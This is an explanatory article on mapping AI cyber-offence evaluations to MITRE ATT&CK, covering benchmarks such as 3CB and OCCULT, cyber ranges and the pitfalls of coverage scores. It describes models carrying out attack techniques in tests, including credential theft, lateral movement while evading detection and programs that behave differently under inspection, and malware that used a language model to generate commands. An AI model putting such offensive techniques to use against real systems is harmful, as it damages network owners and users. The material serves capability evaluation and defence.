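# Using MITRE ATT&amp;CK to structure evaluations of AI cyber offence: what technique coverage shows and where the hierarchy misleads

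## What is MITRE ATT&amp;CK, and how do its tactics, techniques and sub-techniques fit together?

MITRE ATT&CK is a free, public catalogue of what attackers do when they break into computer networks and move around inside them. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, began it in 2013 and now revises it twice a year. Each entry describes one kind of behaviour, such as stealing passwords from a computer's memory, and includes an ID, a list of known cases and advice on detection and prevention. Companies use it to look for gaps in their defences, analysts to describe hacking groups in a common vocabulary, and red teams (people who attack an organisation with its consent, to test it) to plan exercises. More recently, some of the people who test AI systems for hacking ability have started using it to choose tasks and to report which attacker behaviours a model can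 carry out, although MITRE built it for a different purpose.

### Where the catalogue came from

MITRE developed ATT&CK to help detect intruders. In 2010 it set up a research environment, FMX, inside a working part of its own corporate network. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the catalogue's design document, describes FMX as a "living lab" for testing ways to detect an intruder. The researchers assumed that the attacker was already inside and asked how quickly the defenders would find out. In periodic exercises, one team played the intruder while another searched for traces in data from the network's sensors. The main measure of success was how well they detected "documented adversary behavior", so someone first had to document that behaviour. MITRE's staff produced a first version of ATT&CK in September 2013, mostly about Windows networks. The attacking team based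 its scenarios on the catalogue, and the defending team used it to measure progress.

MITRE released the catalogue publicly in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. ATT&CK is usually presented as a matrix, a grid with one column per tactic. In 2017 MITRE added macOS and Linux to what it now calls the Enterprise matrix. Mobile devices and industrial control systems have their own matrices.

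The entries come mostly from public reports of real attacks. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* also lists published research on new techniques as a source, because attackers tend to adopt these quickly. Curators can use their discretion to include a behaviour not yet seen in a real attack if red teams have published it and attackers seem likely to adopt it. Every claim that a particular group used a technique needs a publicly available source, and MITRE does not accept leaked or classified material. Relying on public reports ties the catalogue to real events but also biases it, as Strom and colleagues acknowledge, because the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. There is less evidence for Linux and Mac systems than for Windows, because there are fewer reports of persistent groups attacking them.

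An entry in ATT&CK means roughly that attackers use a behaviour or probably will. A missing entry is only weak evidence that they don't. MITRE also did not set out to list every way of attacking a piece of software, and it refers people who want that to two other catalogues, CAPEC and CWE.

### From a goal down to a single case

ATT&CK has four levels. A **tactic** is the attacker's immediate goal. A **technique** is a way of reaching that goal. A **sub-technique** is a more specific form of one technique, called its **parent technique**. A **procedure** is one concrete way an attacker has carried out a technique or sub-technique.

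Suppose an intruder controls one machine in a company's network and wants passwords to help reach the others. ATT&CK classifies this goal as a tactic called Credential Access.

One of many ways to get passwords is to copy login material from where an operating system stores it. MITRE calls this technique OS Credential Dumping (T1003). According to MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2017), the attacker normally gets passwords in clear text or as hashes, a scrambled form, and the technique applies to Windows, Linux and macOS.

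Operating systems keep credential material in more than one place, so T1003 is divided into sub-techniques. One of these, LSASS Memory (T1003.001), covers theft from the memory of the Local Security Authority Subsystem Service, a part of Windows that handles logins. According to MITRE's *LSASS Memory*, the service holds credential material in its memory after a user logs on, and an attacker with administrator's rights can harvest it and use it to move to other machines. The number after the dot identifies the sub-technique within T1003. Others cover the theft of credentials from the Security Account Manager, another Windows store, and from the password files on Linux.

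The fourth level consists of cases, and MITRE's page for the sub-technique, *OS Credential Dumping: LSASS Memory* (2020), lists dozens of them. During the 2016 attack on Ukraine's electric power system, the group that MITRE tracks as Sandworm Team captured legitimate credentials with a well-known tool, Mimikatz, and then used them. During the 2025 attacks on Poland with wipers, which are programs that destroy data, the attackers "attempted" to dump credentials through LSASS. The page lists both cases as examples of the same sub-technique, although the first was a success and the second is described only as an attempt.

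A procedure is something an attacker did, rather than a narrower category within a sub-technique. A single procedure can involve several techniques. In MITRE's stock example, an attacker stealing credentials from LSASS also uses a scripting tool and injects code into a running process, both of which have their own ATT&CK entries.

Many public reports are too vague to map to a sub-technique. Under T1003, the catalogue records only that the group Sowbug "has used credential dumping tools", so the case stays with the parent technique. According to Strom and colleagues, a procedure should go under the sub-technique if the report is specific enough and otherwise under the parent, but not under both. The curators don't always follow this rule, and one sentence about the password tools of the group APT28 appears word for word on the pages of both the parent and the sub-technique.

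### Why MITRE added sub-techniques in 2020

ATT&CK had no sub-techniques in its first years. Every behaviour was listed as a technique, however broad or narrow, and this became a problem as the catalogue grew. A contributor to the blog of Tripwire, a security company, described the problem in 2019, when the Enterprise matrix had 244 techniques under 12 tactics. Masquerading, which means disguising a malicious file by its name or location, was a single technique that covered a huge variety of tricks. Spearphishing, which means sending fraudulent messages to chosen targets, was split into three techniques, one each for attachments, links and messages sent through outside services.

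The entries were also logically inconsistent. PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows, had its own entry alongside a general one for Scripting, although using PowerShell is one way of scripting. AppleScript and logon scripts also had their own entries. Some of these specific entries came under tactics, such as Persistence and Lateral Movement, that the general entry lacked. But if a logon script can help an attacker keep a foothold, so can scripting, and the general entry should have come under Persistence too. The Tripwire piece attributed this inconsistency to ad hoc principles.

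*Remapping Red Canary with ATT&CK sub-techniques*, by Donohue, Nickels and Graeber, gives another example of two techniques that differed in breadth. (Red Canary is a security company, and Nickels had earlier co-written MITRE's design document.) DLL Search Order Hijacking referred to one narrowly defined behaviour, while Process Injection, the running of malicious code inside a legitimate program, covered many, yet each counted as one technique.

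MITRE responded by adding a third level, the sub-technique, between the technique and the procedure. It could now place narrow techniques under broader ones and divide broad techniques into their variants. Strom and colleagues list aims that include bringing techniques to a similar level of abstraction, reducing their number to a manageable level, and making it possible to add detail later without rewriting the techniques. They also wanted to show that techniques "are not shallow", meaning that one technique can cover many ways of doing it.

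A beta version came out in March 2020 and the full release in July. According to the release notes from MITRE (2020), 266 techniques became 156 techniques and 272 sub-techniques. The number of top-level entries fell by about two fifths, while the total number of entries rose to 428.

The reform made the entries more even but not equal, because MITRE does not aim for equal entries when it decides where one ends and another begins. Strom and colleagues call the curation "as much of an art as it is a science". For each new behaviour, the curators ask what it achieves, how attackers perform it, who uses it, how a defender would detect it, what would stop it, and whether defenders would think of it as a separate thing.

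The design document illustrates this process with two examples. Process Injection became a technique with its own sub-techniques because its core behaviour is distinct and its variants differ enough to describe separately. SQL injection, a very common attack in which malformed input to a website makes its database run the attacker's code, got no entry of its own. MITRE treated it as a detail of a broader technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application, because defenders look for all its forms in much the same logs and prevent them with much the same programming habits. This suits defenders, but the entries are more awkward as units in a test of skill, because nothing in the process ensures that any two are equally hard to carry out or equally harmful.

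### The rules of the hierarchy, and its present size

Each sub-technique has exactly one parent technique, so techniques and sub-techniques form a simple tree. MITRE considered allowing several parents and found cases where it might have made sense, but decided that the resulting relationships would be too difficult to maintain.

Tactics are tags, and a technique can carry more than one. Scheduled Task/Job, in which an attacker gets the operating system to run something at a chosen time, can serve both Persistence (keeping a foothold, for instance through a restart) and Privilege Escalation (gaining more rights on the machine). It appears in both columns of the matrix, so adding up the techniques in each column gives a larger number than the catalogue contains. A sub-technique doesn't have to carry every tactic of its parent.

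Some techniques have no sub-techniques. ATT&CK's designers wanted a uniform structure but found it hard to achieve in practice, because some behaviours do not divide naturally into kinds. They give the example of Two-Factor Authentication Interception, in which an attacker captures the second proof of identity that many logins require after the password.

The current version, v20, came out on 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), its Enterprise matrix has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Two of the tactics replaced an older one, Defense Evasion, in the April 2026 release. Since July 2020 the matrix has grown by a net 278 entries. About three quarters of that growth has been in sub-techniques, which is more or less what the reform was for, but the 227 techniques are still not far short of the 244 that looked unwieldy in 2019. There are now about two sub-techniques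 per technique on average, but the number varies a lot, and some techniques have none.

### Goals without an order

In print the matrix looks like a timeline, with the break-in towards the left and the damage at the far right. It isn't one. The model that does work as a timeline is older and comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin, three of whose staff set it out in a paper that drew on intrusions the company had seen between 2004 and 2010. In the Cyber Kill Chain, as Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin describe it in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, an intrusion has seven phases:

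1. reconnaissance, the choice and study of a target
2. weaponization, the packing of malicious code into something deliverable
3. delivery, for example by email
4. exploitation, when the code first runs
5. installation of a lasting way in
6. command and control, a channel back to the attacker
7. actions on objectives, such as the theft of data

The attacker has to complete every stage in turn, so the defender needs to stop the attack at only one. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three intrusion attempts from one campaign. The first carried an exploit for a flaw the defenders had not known about, but it failed because they blocked its delivery.

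ATT&CK's tactics have no set order, and an intrusion need not include all of them. MITRE says this is because attackers' goals change during an operation. For example, an intruder may steal credentials, use them to reach a second machine, look around there, and steal credentials again. Showing a technique under ten of ATT&CK's fifteen tactics therefore doesn't mean someone is two thirds of the way through an attack, whereas reaching the fifth of the kill chain's seven phases does mean that only two remain.

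ATT&CK is also more detailed than the kill chain, which groups moving to other machines, collecting data and carrying it out of the network into its last phase. ATT&CK has a tactic for each. This fits its origin in exercises where the intruder was already inside the network. Strom and colleagues place ATT&CK at a middle level of abstraction. Above it are models like the kill chain, which are too general to show individual actions, and below it are databases of specific exploits, which give little idea of when an attacker would want to use one.

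### How evaluators test AI systems

ATT&CK contains no tests of AI, so finding out whether a model can carry out a technique requires a capability evaluation. This is a test, run in a controlled environment, of what an AI system can do, here in cyber offence. The cheapest kind measures knowledge with a question set. The model answers questions about vulnerabilities, threat reports or good practice, and the evaluator marks the answers. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of several benchmarks, keeps its question sets separate from its practical exercises, which run in isolated software environments where the model must do the work itself.

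Many practical exercises are capture-the-flag tasks, modelled on competitions that human hackers have long held. The evaluator hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or machine, and a model solves the task by producing the flag. These tasks are easy to score and can be small enough to isolate a single skill. Some of these short tests are becoming too easy. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published by the testing company Irregular in September 2026, reports that OpenAI's model averaged 100% on the company's single-skill challenges in simulated network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but scored 52% on evasion, the avoidance of detection.

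A cyber range is a more demanding test, in which the model must complete an attack of many steps on a simulated network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built one range around a 32-step attack on a corporate network and another around a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Both require a model to combine different kinds of skill, according to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. In May 2026 AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had finished the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, the first time any model had completed the industrial range. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, is an enterprise network with no deliberately planted way in, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, according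 to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the model can do but is little evidence of what a member of the public could get it to do.

Studies of human uplift examine how much more a person can do with a model's help. AI companies use this idea to define dangerous capability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects their definitions. Amazon's, for instance, is based on "material uplift" to a moderately skilled attacker, beyond what public research and tools already offer. Measuring that properly would require comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) instead follows one undergraduate with no hacking experience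 who used an AI agent to attempt tasks from a national capture-the-flag contest. A single case like this can show in some detail how a beginner works with such a tool, but it can't quantify the uplift.

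## Why organise AI cyber evaluations by technique, and who has done so?

Evaluators have to decide which skills to test. Many benchmarks reuse problems from past hacking competitions, so they test the skills that the competition organisers chose. If a model solves 40% of these problems, it is hard to tell how much of a real attacker's work it could do. Some evaluators therefore use ATT&CK to choose which skills to test.

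### The case for using the catalogue

ATT&CK gives evaluators a list to choose tasks from, so they can cover an attacker's whole range of activity, including the parts that no ready-made puzzle covers. Anurin, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, argue that all the skills a hacking operation needs are difficult to classify, so they turn to classifications that security professionals already use. They mention five, including the Cyber Kill Chain, and choose ATT&CK as the most comprehensive and the most widely adopted.

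If an evaluator reports results against ATT&CK, readers can also see which techniques have no task, and other people can write the missing tasks. Readers can't see what is missing from a collection of competition problems, because there is no full list to compare it with. Anurin and colleagues invited the security community to write tasks for techniques they hadn't covered. In their summary of *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* on the forum LessWrong, they give "legibility and coverage" as the aims of the approach.

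Results by technique also allow finer comparisons between models. Two models with similar averages may be good at different things, which matters to someone deciding what to guard against. Shared technique IDs also help readers find different evaluators' results on the same behaviour, because an ID such as T1003.001 has a published definition, whereas a home-made label like "credential attacks" could cover many behaviours. But the scores may still not be comparable, because evaluators can give the model different tools, hints and numbers of attempts. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of benchmarks in this field, warns that results are often sensitive to such conditions. It therefore presents its figures for reference within each benchmark and advises against using them to rank models across benchmarks.

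The most practical reason to organise evaluations by technique is that defenders already use ATT&CK's vocabulary, even to compare security products before buying them, as Strom and colleagues describe. If a test shows that a model can steal credentials from LSASS memory, a company can look up ATT&CK's detection advice for that technique and check whether its own tools would detect it. Knowing that a model solved seven out of ten competition problems is much less useful to the company. Google DeepMind's attack-chain framework is also meant to help defenders decide where to focus their effort.

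Evaluators of defensive AI also use ATT&CK labels. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find malicious events in Windows logs. Each agent gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records, with no hints, and has to identify the exact times of the malicious events. The benchmark uses 106 real attack procedures, which span 86 sub-techniques and 12 tactics. Researchers could in principle compare these results with offensive ones to look for sub-techniques that AI attackers manage and AI defenders miss, which would be very difficult without a common list.

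### Three kinds of coverage

Defenders generally use "coverage" to mean the part of ATT&CK they can detect or prevent. In work on AI attackers, the word can mean three other things.

**Tested coverage** is the share of catalogue entries for which an evaluation has at least one task. It does not depend on how any model performs. **Demonstrated coverage** is the share of entries for which the model met a stated success threshold. If the catalogue has N entries at the chosen level, T of them have a task, and the model meets the threshold on D of those T, tested coverage is T/N and demonstrated coverage is D/N.

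Suppose a catalogue has 200 techniques, an evaluator has written tasks for 40, and a model passes on 30. Tested coverage is 20% and demonstrated coverage is 15%, but the model passed on 75% of the techniques it was tested on. A press release could report either the 15% or the 75%, and they give opposite impressions. The 15% counts the 160 untested techniques as failures, so it is best read as a minimum, and it can rise without any change in the model. If the evaluator writes tasks for 40 more techniques and the same model passes on half of them, demonstrated coverage rises from 15% to 25%.

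The third kind is coverage in real misuse, the share of entries that appear in known cases of attackers using AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) maps a year of Anthropic's investigations in this way. This share can exceed both of the others because attackers may use AI for things that no evaluator has tested. It also depends on which cases investigators found.

A technique's presence in a real case shows little about how much of the work the AI did. LameHug, malware that the hacking group APT28 used in 2025, sent built-in task descriptions, written in ordinary language, to an openly available Chinese model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and ran the commands the model returned. Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at MITRE, called the operation "fairly primitive" in an interview with Infosecurity Magazine. Human operators had scripted all the control, and the model handled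 only low-level activities. An analyst could reasonably list several ATT&CK techniques for this campaign, but the list would be poor evidence that the model could have chosen or combined them itself.

### 3CB: fifteen tasks for fourteen tactics

3CB, released in October 2024, was the first clear attempt to build a set of practical hacking tasks from ATT&CK. In each of its 15 challenges, the model types commands into a simulated terminal connected to a small isolated network and has to obtain a hidden flag. The challenges don't prescribe a route, so there may be several ways to succeed. The team wrote every challenge from scratch so that models could not have memorised the answers.

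| Tactic, as 3CB lists it | Challenge | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | nmap | Scan for a simple web service and get the flag from it |
| Initial Access | spearphish | Get a simulated target, who opens every emailed link, to visit an address the model is watching |
| Execution | rce | Find a vulnerable service and use it to read a file |
| Persistence | authkeys | Add a login key to a machine and log in with it |
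| Privilege Escalation | binpwn | Analyse a program that asks for a password |
| Privilege Escalation | setuid | Get administrator's rights from a program by giving it the right password |
| Defense Evasion | sign | Sign a program so that a checker accepts it |
| Defense Evasion | debugger | Make a program that behaves differently under inspection |
| Credential Access | bashhist | Find an administrator's password in a very long command history |
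| Discovery | hiddenusers | Find all the users of a machine, including a deleted one |
| Lateral Movement | sshhijack | Take over an open connection to read a file on another machine |
| Collection | writenull | Recover a flag that a running program reveals only in its calls to the operating system |
| Command and Control | nodecontrol | Communicate with a receiver that expects commands hidden in network packets |
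| Exfiltration | exfil | Download a large file over a slow connection and compute its hash |
| Impact | deface | Alter a website as requested |

Anurin and colleagues say that they covered all 14 tactics ATT&CK had at the time, but their table names only 13. It omits Resource Development, which is about preparing tools and other resources for an attack. The omission seems to come from the challenge called sign, which the table lists under Defense Evasion but the results label T1587, a Resource Development technique. Similarly, the table lists binpwn under Privilege Escalation, but the results give it the ID of a Credential Access technique. All 14 tactics have a task if one goes by the IDs.

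The share of ATT&CK that these 15 tasks cover depends heavily on whether sub-techniques are counted. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* uses version 15.1 of the catalogue, from April 2024, which had 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques. It adds the two together when it describes the aim of "extending coverage to all 637 techniques", but elsewhere it gives the aim as all 202.

| Unit | Number in version 15.1 | Number with a 3CB task | Tested coverage |
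|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| Techniques | 202 | 15 at most | 7.4% at most |
| Techniques and sub-techniques | 637 | 15 at most | 2.4% at most |

The last two rows count one entry per task. The 2.4% figure would be higher if a task that tests a sub-technique also counted towards its parent technique. Anurin and colleagues list the missing techniques and sub-techniques among the benchmark's limitations, but a reader who sees only "all ATT&CK categories" could easily overestimate how many techniques it covers.

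A small sample can tell us a lot about a much larger set if it is chosen at random. Pollsters learn a lot about millions of voters from a thousand chosen more or less at random. If someone had drawn 15 of the 637 entries at random and written a fair task for each, a model that passed all 15 would very likely pass most of the rest. The usual calculation gives at least 82%, with 95% confidence. If a model passed only 8 of the 15, the plausible range would be much wider, from about 27% to 79%.

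3CB selected its tasks using an expert's ratings of every ATT&CK entry for relevance and difficulty of simulation, so they are not a random sample. The easiest entries needed no simulated organisation, network traffic or human behaviour, while the hardest needed simulated people and would probably raise legal problems. This was a sensible use of limited time, but it favours behaviours that can be tested in a small container with a terminal. Several tasks also depend on features of Linux and similar systems, whereas the public reports behind ATT&CK cover Windows much more. Nobody can therefore use sampling statistics to extrapolate from the 15 entries tested to all 637.

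### What 3CB found, and why its scores are out of date

Anurin and colleagues tested 14 models in 80 agent configurations, which varied features such as the instructions and the required command format. They ran each model at least ten times on each challenge in each configuration, although their results mark some combinations of model and challenge as untested. The command format has nothing to do with hacking, but it made a large difference for some models. GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher when it wrote commands in XML than when it used JSON.

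Because results depended so much on the set-up, the team counted a model as capable of a challenge in principle if it succeeded in any attempt, in any configuration. They reasoned that a well-funded attacker could probably find a better set-up than theirs. They also counted refusals as failures, which is one reason OpenAI's o1 models did badly.

The generous threshold makes the number of attempts matter. For the results with each model's best configuration, the number of runs ranged from 10 to 228, with a median of 20. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, and a 99% chance in 228. Two equally able models could therefore get different demonstrated coverage just because the evaluators ran one more often.

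Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average success rate of 59%, and GPT-4o came second. Claude solved the debugger challenge every time, while GPT-4o solved it in 43% of runs. But GPT-4o solved rce, one of the hardest challenges, which Claude never did. The smaller models failed most challenges.

The meaning of "coverage" can easily shift, as the 3CB entry in the survey of benchmarks mentioned above shows. The survey lists GPT-4o's coverage as "100% (15/15)", which is the share of 3CB's tasks that the model solved at least once. As a share of the techniques in the catalogue, it would be at most 7.4%. The survey also lists an average success rate of 73% for GPT-4o, which is hard to reconcile with its second place behind a model that averaged 59%.

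All these scores are out of date, because they describe models from 2024 and the frontier has since moved from single tasks to whole networks like AISI's Zero Energy. There has also been a large change within the past year. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports on research at RAND, an American research organisation. An earlier RAND study had found no statistically significant benefit from using AI for offensive cyber tasks, and its participants almost never solved the harder challenges. RAND concluded that by April 2026 AI agents had made offensive capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise.

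3CB is still available and may still be in use. Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, hosted on a UK government page, is a version for a collection of tests that anyone can install. But short, isolated tasks now distinguish the best models less well, which Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* gives as a reason for building longer scenarios. This is also a problem for coverage scores. If a model passes nearly every task, its demonstrated coverage nearly equals the tested coverage, so the score mostly measures how many tasks the evaluators have written.

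### OCCULT: MITRE's own framework

MITRE published its own evaluation framework, *OCCULT* (Offensive Cyber Capability Unified LLM Testing), in February 2025, after starting work in spring 2024. Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) wanted to move away from all-or-nothing, capture-the-flag-style tests and relate a model's results to real threats. Marissa Dotter told Infosecurity Magazine that most existing benchmarks were "one-off tests" or focused on specific tasks.

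Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* describes three dimensions along which OCCULT classifies a test. The first is the part of an attacker's work that the test covers, expressed as ATT&CK tactics such as Lateral Movement. The second is the model's role, which may be to advise a human, work with an attack platform such as MITRE's Caldera, or act on its own. The third is the reasoning involved, such as planning or making sense of an unfamiliar network.

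The second and third dimensions add information that an ATT&CK ID lacks. An evaluator could ask a model a question about stealing credentials or have it steal some on a simulated network. The evaluator could file both tests under the same technique, but success at the second is much stronger evidence of a dangerous ability.

Kouremetis and colleagues built three prototype benchmarks. One, the Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL), is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Its questions describe scenarios in which details such as usernames change between runs, so that a model can't rely on memorised answers. According to Cyber Security News, the short version has 30 questions about 44 techniques, and DeepSeek-R1 got all of them right. On a longer version with 183 questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.8% and GPT-4o 85.2%. The models did worst on two techniques for attacking passwords and accounts,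 averaging below 50%. Kouremetis and colleagues say that DeepSeek-R1 was the first model they had found to pass 90%.

Another benchmark compares models with BloodHound, a tool that finds possible attack paths through Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers. The models had to find similar information in synthetic data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B identified 52.5% of the high-value targets but scored 35% on one of the more complex queries.

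In the remaining benchmark, models act as attackers in CyberLayer, MITRE's simulation of a computer network. One scenario required them to spread from machine to machine without being detected. Llama 3.1-70B reached the objective in 8 steps and left 32 traces, while Cohere's Command R+ took 34 steps and left 200. An agent that chose its actions at random took 130 steps, according to GBHackers' *MITRE Releases OCCULT Framework to Address AI Security Challenges* (2025). Cyber Security News reports that all the models set off three to five times as many alerts as human operators.

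The three benchmarks show that it is easy to cover many techniques with weak evidence. TACTL's short version touches 44 techniques, about three times as many as 3CB, but a correct answer shows only that the model recognised the right option. It has fewer questions than techniques, so some questions must cover more than one, and a wrong answer to one of these may not reveal which technique the model failed to understand. The CyberLayer scenario provides much more evidence of what a model can do, including how efficiently and quietly it works. But each scenario takes a lot of work to build, so someone who wants a high coverage number quickly will be tempted to write multiple-choice questions instead.

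OCCULT's scores are for models from early 2025 or earlier, so they are as dated as 3CB's. Its way of classifying tests has dated less.

### Other evaluations that use ATT&CK labels

Since then many evaluators have linked their tests to ATT&CK, but in quite different ways. Some ask models for advice. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) uses 100 prompts based on common techniques under eight tactics, and compares this approach with an earlier ATT&CK test in Meta's CyberSecEval. *Autonomous Adversaries*, from the security company Splunk, reports similar tests by another company, Robust Intelligence, in which models agreed to help about 90% of the time and gave accurate instructions in about 45% of cases. Results differed by operating system; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 44.8 for Linux and 57.8 for macOS. Splunk says that tests do not yet exist for all techniques.

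Other evaluations use ATT&CK for a particular setting. *CritBench* (2026) maps its 81 tasks about digital electricity substations to ATT&CK's separate matrix for industrial control systems. The percentage of that matrix covered would not be comparable with the percentage of the Enterprise matrix covered, although both could be called ATT&CK coverage.

Evaluators can also use ATT&CK to imitate known attackers. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), AI agents took on the profiles of five documented hacking groups, including APT28, and attacked simulated networks defended by other AI agents. The experiment tested whether investigators can still identify a group by its habitual techniques if an AI can copy them. MITRE had already advised against identifying groups by techniques alone, because many groups use the same ones. A group's profile is a good way for evaluators to choose tasks, since it lists techniques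 that a real attacker has used together.

Sometimes the mapping is so loose that it loses the advantage of a shared vocabulary. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, tested six AI systems on penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. They say that they mapped their tasks to seven ATT&CK tactics:

- reconnaissance
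- credential attacks
- exploitation
- post-exploitation
- man-in-the-middle
- web exploitation
- Active Directory attacks

Only the first category names an ATT&CK tactic. "Post-exploitation" combines privilege escalation and lateral movement, which are separate tactics in ATT&CK, and "Active Directory attacks" describes a target more than a goal. The categories are reasonable for a penetration tester, and they made it clear that all six systems failed every man-in-the-middle task, in which the attacker intercepts traffic between two parties. But combining these results with 3CB's would require reclassifying each task.

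Technique labels also don't determine how realistic a test should be. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes a persistent trade-off in this research between rigorous evaluation and realistic operations. Isolated tasks are easier to score and to label with a single technique than a long attack on a realistic network, which involves many techniques.

### The frontier companies' advice

The companies that build the most advanced models have also recommended ATT&CK, but for the more limited purpose of threat modelling, which means working out who might use a model to cause harm and how. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, suggests using the Cyber Kill Chain to describe how an attack progresses, ATT&CK to identify the attacker's tactics and techniques, and STRIDE, which began at Microsoft, to sort types of threat.

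The process begins with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. Companies should study past catastrophes like NotPetya, malware that caused enormous damage in 2017, and write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the techniques and the likely impact. They should state their assumptions about the attacker's skills and resources, then look for bottlenecks, the steps that most hold an attacker back and where AI help would make the most difference. The Forum also advises companies to consider linking each threat model explicitly to particular evaluations, and to revise the models as attackers change their methods.

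Under this approach, evaluators should test a technique because it matters in a scenario. They might test one difficult step in several ways and leave out dozens of techniques that any attacker could already perform with free tools. The resulting low tested coverage would not be a flaw in the evaluation.

According to the Forum, the companies' danger thresholds mostly concern whether a model can significantly help people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out a whole attack by itself. Meta's first threshold, for example, is the automated end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network that follows best security practice. No percentage of ATT&CK techniques would amount to reaching such a threshold, though results by technique may help to explain why a model did or didn't reach it.

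### MITRE's warning about coverage

MITRE has warned against treating coverage as a target. Strom and colleagues write that in general "coverage of every ATT&CK technique is unrealistic" and that the catalogue isn't meant as a checklist. They give several reasons, mostly with defenders in mind.

Some behaviours in ATT&CK are also part of ordinary work. Attackers look up a computer's network settings to find out where they are, but so do staff fixing a connection. A company that raised an alarm every time would give its analysts too many false alarms, so keeping a record may be enough. A technique can also be carried out through many procedures, and nobody can know all of them in advance. A tool that detects one way of looking up the network settings may miss another. Strom and colleagues therefore say that anyone who maps to ATT&CK should be able to explain which procedures they cover. They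 also ask how many detection rules a company needs before it can say that it covers a technique, and leave the answer to the company.

Virkud, Inam and colleagues note in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* that organisations increasingly judge their security by ATT&CK coverage, and that vendors build ATT&CK into the design and marketing of their security products. But they say it remains unclear whether coverage is a suitable security metric.

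It is unclear whether the warning applies to tests of AI attackers. Strom and colleagues address it to red teams as well as defenders, but their reason about false alarms has no direct equivalent here. Testing whether a model can look up network settings doesn't leave anyone with false alarms to deal with. However, an evaluator learns very little from the result, since almost any computer user can do the same, and a simple coverage score counts it as much as a technique that takes years of experience.

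The reason about procedures applies fully to AI models, because a model may succeed with one procedure for a technique and fail with another, just as a detection tool may catch one and miss another. An evaluator who reports a technique as covered should therefore be able to say which procedure the model used and on what kind of system.

The biggest difference is that a gap in coverage can be a serious problem for a defender, because an intruder can look for it and use it, while an attacker can often work around one. For example, a model that can't steal passwords from memory might still log in to the next machine with one it finds in a carelessly stored file. So an evaluator doesn't need anything close to full coverage to show that a model is dangerous, because one successful route through a realistic network may be enough.

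An evaluator who wants to show that a model is safe is in the defender's position. To conclude that a model can't get hold of credentials, the evaluator would need to rule out every route, because a model that fails at most techniques might still succeed with another. MITRE's warning matters most here, since the catalogue doesn't list every route.

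## What does solving one task show about a technique?

Every coverage score relies on the assumption that if a model solves a task labelled with a technique, it can perform that technique. Anurin and colleagues make this assumption openly, designing each 3CB challenge so that a model's success "accurately reflects its ability to apply the technique described in that challenge". The assumption is sometimes fair, but a technique covers many procedures, and a task usually calls for only one of them. The model may also find the flag without using the technique, and the task may be far easier than the same job on a real network. Failures can mislead too, because models sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to hacking.

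### One technique, many procedures

MITRE (2020) gives two procedures for System Network Configuration Discovery, the technique of looking up a machine's network settings. On Windows, an attacker can run the built-in program ipconfig or get the same details from a PowerShell function. MITRE considers covering every procedure of one technique as unrealistic as covering every technique in the catalogue, partly because defenders often can't know all the procedures in advance.

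In this example the two procedures are about equally easy, and a model that manages one can almost certainly manage the other. But procedures under the same sub-technique can also differ greatly in difficulty. For instance, an attacker who wants the passwords in a Windows machine's memory may be able to use a well-known tool such as Mimikatz. If security software deletes the tool on arrival, the attacker needs another way to get the passwords, and finding one may take much more skill.

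"The model can perform this technique" is therefore ambiguous. A single genuine success proves that the model can perform the technique in at least one way on at least one system, but it is weak evidence that the model can perform it in whatever way a particular target requires. Serious attackers need to adapt to their targets. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. According to CISA (2024), the US government's cyber defence agency, the group typically follows the same pattern of behaviour but tailors its methods to each victim's systems.

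Evidence that a model can perform a technique builds up slowly. Suppose a technique has eight known procedures. An evaluator picks three at random and builds a task for each, and the model solves all three. There are 56 ways to pick three procedures from eight. If the model could manage only four of the eight, it would solve all three tasks in 4 of those 56 cases, or about 7% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, three successes out of three therefore show only that the model can manage at least half of the known procedures. After a single success, it remains possible that the model can manage only that procedure.

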